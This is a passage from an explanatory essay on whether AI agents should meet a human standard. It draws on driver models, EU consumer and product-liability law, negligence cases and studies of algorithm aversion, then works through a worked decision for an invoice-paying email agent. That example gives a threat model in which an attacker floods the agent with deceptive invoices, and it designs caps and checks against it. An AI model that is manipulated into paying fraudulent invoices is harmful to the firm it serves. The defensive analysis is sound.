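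This model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The other usually braked much earlier than the drivers did, perhaps because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the first model, because every driver in the sample avoided a crash. But the two models represent very different drivers, and the regulation allows guidance from either. A firm could make the same mistake by assuming, without testing any clerks, that a careful clerk would always notice a changed bank account.

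Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a stricter model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) says the model can both brake and steer away. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the model's reaction times come from real drivers who were looking at the road when the danger arose. Waymo can make the standard harder to meet by assuming faster reactions, which is similar to choosing a higher percentile of human drivers.

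An equivalent for invoices would be clerks whose screen recordings show that they looked at the bank details before paying. Like the driver watching the road, they are attentive but haven't been warned. A firm that wants a higher standard could use only the best quarter of these clerks. It should pick them by their results on half the invoices and score them on the other half, because some of the best results on any one set will be due to luck.

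Even for cars, the human standard is only one of several requirements. The UN forum that sets vehicle rules adopted a regulation for fully automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must match or exceed a competent human driver, and must also have audited safety management, show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, record safety data and keep monitoring performance once the cars are on the road.

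### Consumers and professionals

European consumer law has a human standard that at first looks closer to the shopping example. In *Gut Springenheide*, a 1998 case about egg labels, the EU's Court of Justice referred to an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 uses this average consumer to decide whether a trader's conduct is misleading. Its preamble says the test isn't statistical, so a court doesn't have to count how many shoppers a page deceives. In *Compass Banca* in 2024, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions.

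This standard, however, is a test of the trader's conduct. If a page would mislead the average consumer, the shop may have broken the law, but that doesn't show that an agent misled by the page was good enough to sell. The directive also protects groups that are especially vulnerable, for example because of age or credulity, by basing the test on how an average member of the group would react. If a developer argues that its agent is no more gullible than such a group, that is a good reason to protect the agent's users but does little to justify letting it shop alone.

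The law of professional negligence is a better precedent for an agent that does a job. In the English case *Bolam* (1957), the court held that a doctor isn't negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. The standard depends on the role, so a learner driver in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971) had to meet the standard of a competent, experienced driver, although everyone knew she was a beginner. By analogy, an agent that does a bookkeeper's work should be compared with a competent bookkeeper, even if most users could do no better than the agent.

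Courts can also find that a whole profession's standard is too low. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords held that expert opinion in a doctor's favour must have a logical basis. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after setting out without working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners provided such radios, but the court still held the owner responsible because the sets were cheap and useful. A developer could be in a similar position if its agent doesn't check bank details when it could do so with almost no effort, even if most clerks never check them.

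Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers software, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was negligent, so showing that a human would have made the same error may not help the maker. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a wrongly paid invoice.

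### Whether people judge machines more harshly

A firm's system might meet a human standard and still lose customers' trust if customers forgive people's mistakes more easily than a machine's. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, participants could bet on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

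A Chinese survey by Peng Liu and colleagues (2019) found that people wanted driverless cars to be about four or five times as safe as human drivers. *Automated vehicles* cites research finding that a standard higher than that of careful and competent drivers could significantly raise public support. In another study for the British government, people were more willing to accept the careful and competent standard when they understood that it was higher than average.

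But people don't judge machines more harshly in every case. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants who was to blame for fatal crashes in cars that a person and an automated system controlled together. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the person more. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues found that participants tended to judge machines by the outcome and people by their intentions. They judged machines more harshly for accidents that caused physical harm and people more harshly for unfair treatment.

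Some of the harsher judgement may be reasonable. A clerk's mistake shows a weakness in one person, who may learn from it, whereas the same mistake by an agent suggests that every copy would make it until the developer changes something. Losing more confidence in the agent is then a response to a real difference in risk. This supports stricter limits on errors that can spread, but not treating an isolated $50 loss as worse because software caused it.

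### A worked decision for an email agent

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 invoices a month, of which about five are fraudulent, averaging $4,000 each. The firm wants to know whether an agent can take over from its clerks, and it sets three conditions: the agent must be no worse than competent clerks, no single incident may cost more than $10,000, and the payment software must enforce limits on what the agent can do.

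For the human comparison, 120 clerks who haven't been warned each spend a morning on a simulated inbox with 95 genuine invoices and five false ones. The agent processes the same inbox in separate runs, with the same access to supplier records.

| | Clerks | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent invoices paid | 12% | 8% |
| Genuine invoices wrongly held | 3% | 4% |
| Expected fraud loss per month | $2,400 | $1,600 |

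The agent passes the human comparison. Its failure rate is between about 1 and 7 percentage points lower than the clerks' (a 90% interval), given 600 fraudulent invoices for the agent, 600 for the clerks, and a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same clerk. The agent delays about ten more genuine invoices a month than the clerks do, which the firm can accept.

The agent fails the limit on harm. Suppose an attacker finds a style of invoice that works on this model half the time and sends 100 of them overnight, for $4,000 each. The agent would pay about 50, and the firm would lose $200,000, 20 times its limit. The monthly average of $1,600 does not reflect this risk because it assumes the usual five frauds. A clerk might also pay the first few, but would probably wonder why 100 new suppliers had written on the same night.

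The firm therefore restricts what the agent can do. The agent may pay an account that the firm has paid before, as long as the invoice matches an order. It may pay a new or changed account up to $500 at a time and $2,000 a day, counted across all copies of the agent. For anything larger, a clerk telephones the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice. The payment software enforces these rules, so a persuasive email can't change them.

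A person also reviews all payments to new accounts at least every five days. The most the firm can lose through these accounts between reviews is then 5 × $2,000, or $10,000, which meets the limit even if the agent falls for every message. With monthly reviews, the same daily cap would allow a loss of about $60,000. These rules don't stop a known supplier from billing for goods that never arrived, so the firm needs a separate check on deliveries.

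The restrictions take up staff time. If 60 genuine invoices a month each need a ten-minute telephone call, clerks will spend ten hours a month on them. The clerks can also make mistakes, so the firm should test the agent, the software and the telephone check together. It should compare their combined failure rate with the clerks' 12%, since the firm would be using all three.

Retries need a separate rule. If each attempt independently has an 8% chance of success, an attacker has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, but only a 22% chance in three. The firm could stop all automatic payments to new accounts for the day after the agent rejects three suspicious invoices. An attacker could then delay payments to genuine new suppliers by sending three obvious fakes every morning, so a clerk should be able to lift the block quickly.

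The three conditions are not equally important for a shopping agent. Suppose an agent leaves a pre-ticked $9 warranty in the basket 45% of the time. It does better than the people in *SusBench*, and no single user loses much. Over a million such checkouts, though, its users would pay about $4 million for warranties they didn't ask for. Software that clears every optional extra before payment would prevent most of this at little cost, so the developer should add it whatever the human rate is. The user's budget can be the absolute limit, and the agent can ask before buying anything that wasn't in the request.

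Either agent's results apply only to the version tested. An update changes every copy of a model at once, whereas replacing a clerk who leaves brings in only one person with new habits. The firm should repeat the comparison after each update, keep the payment caps in place meanwhile, and return to the earlier version or to its clerks if the new version fails.
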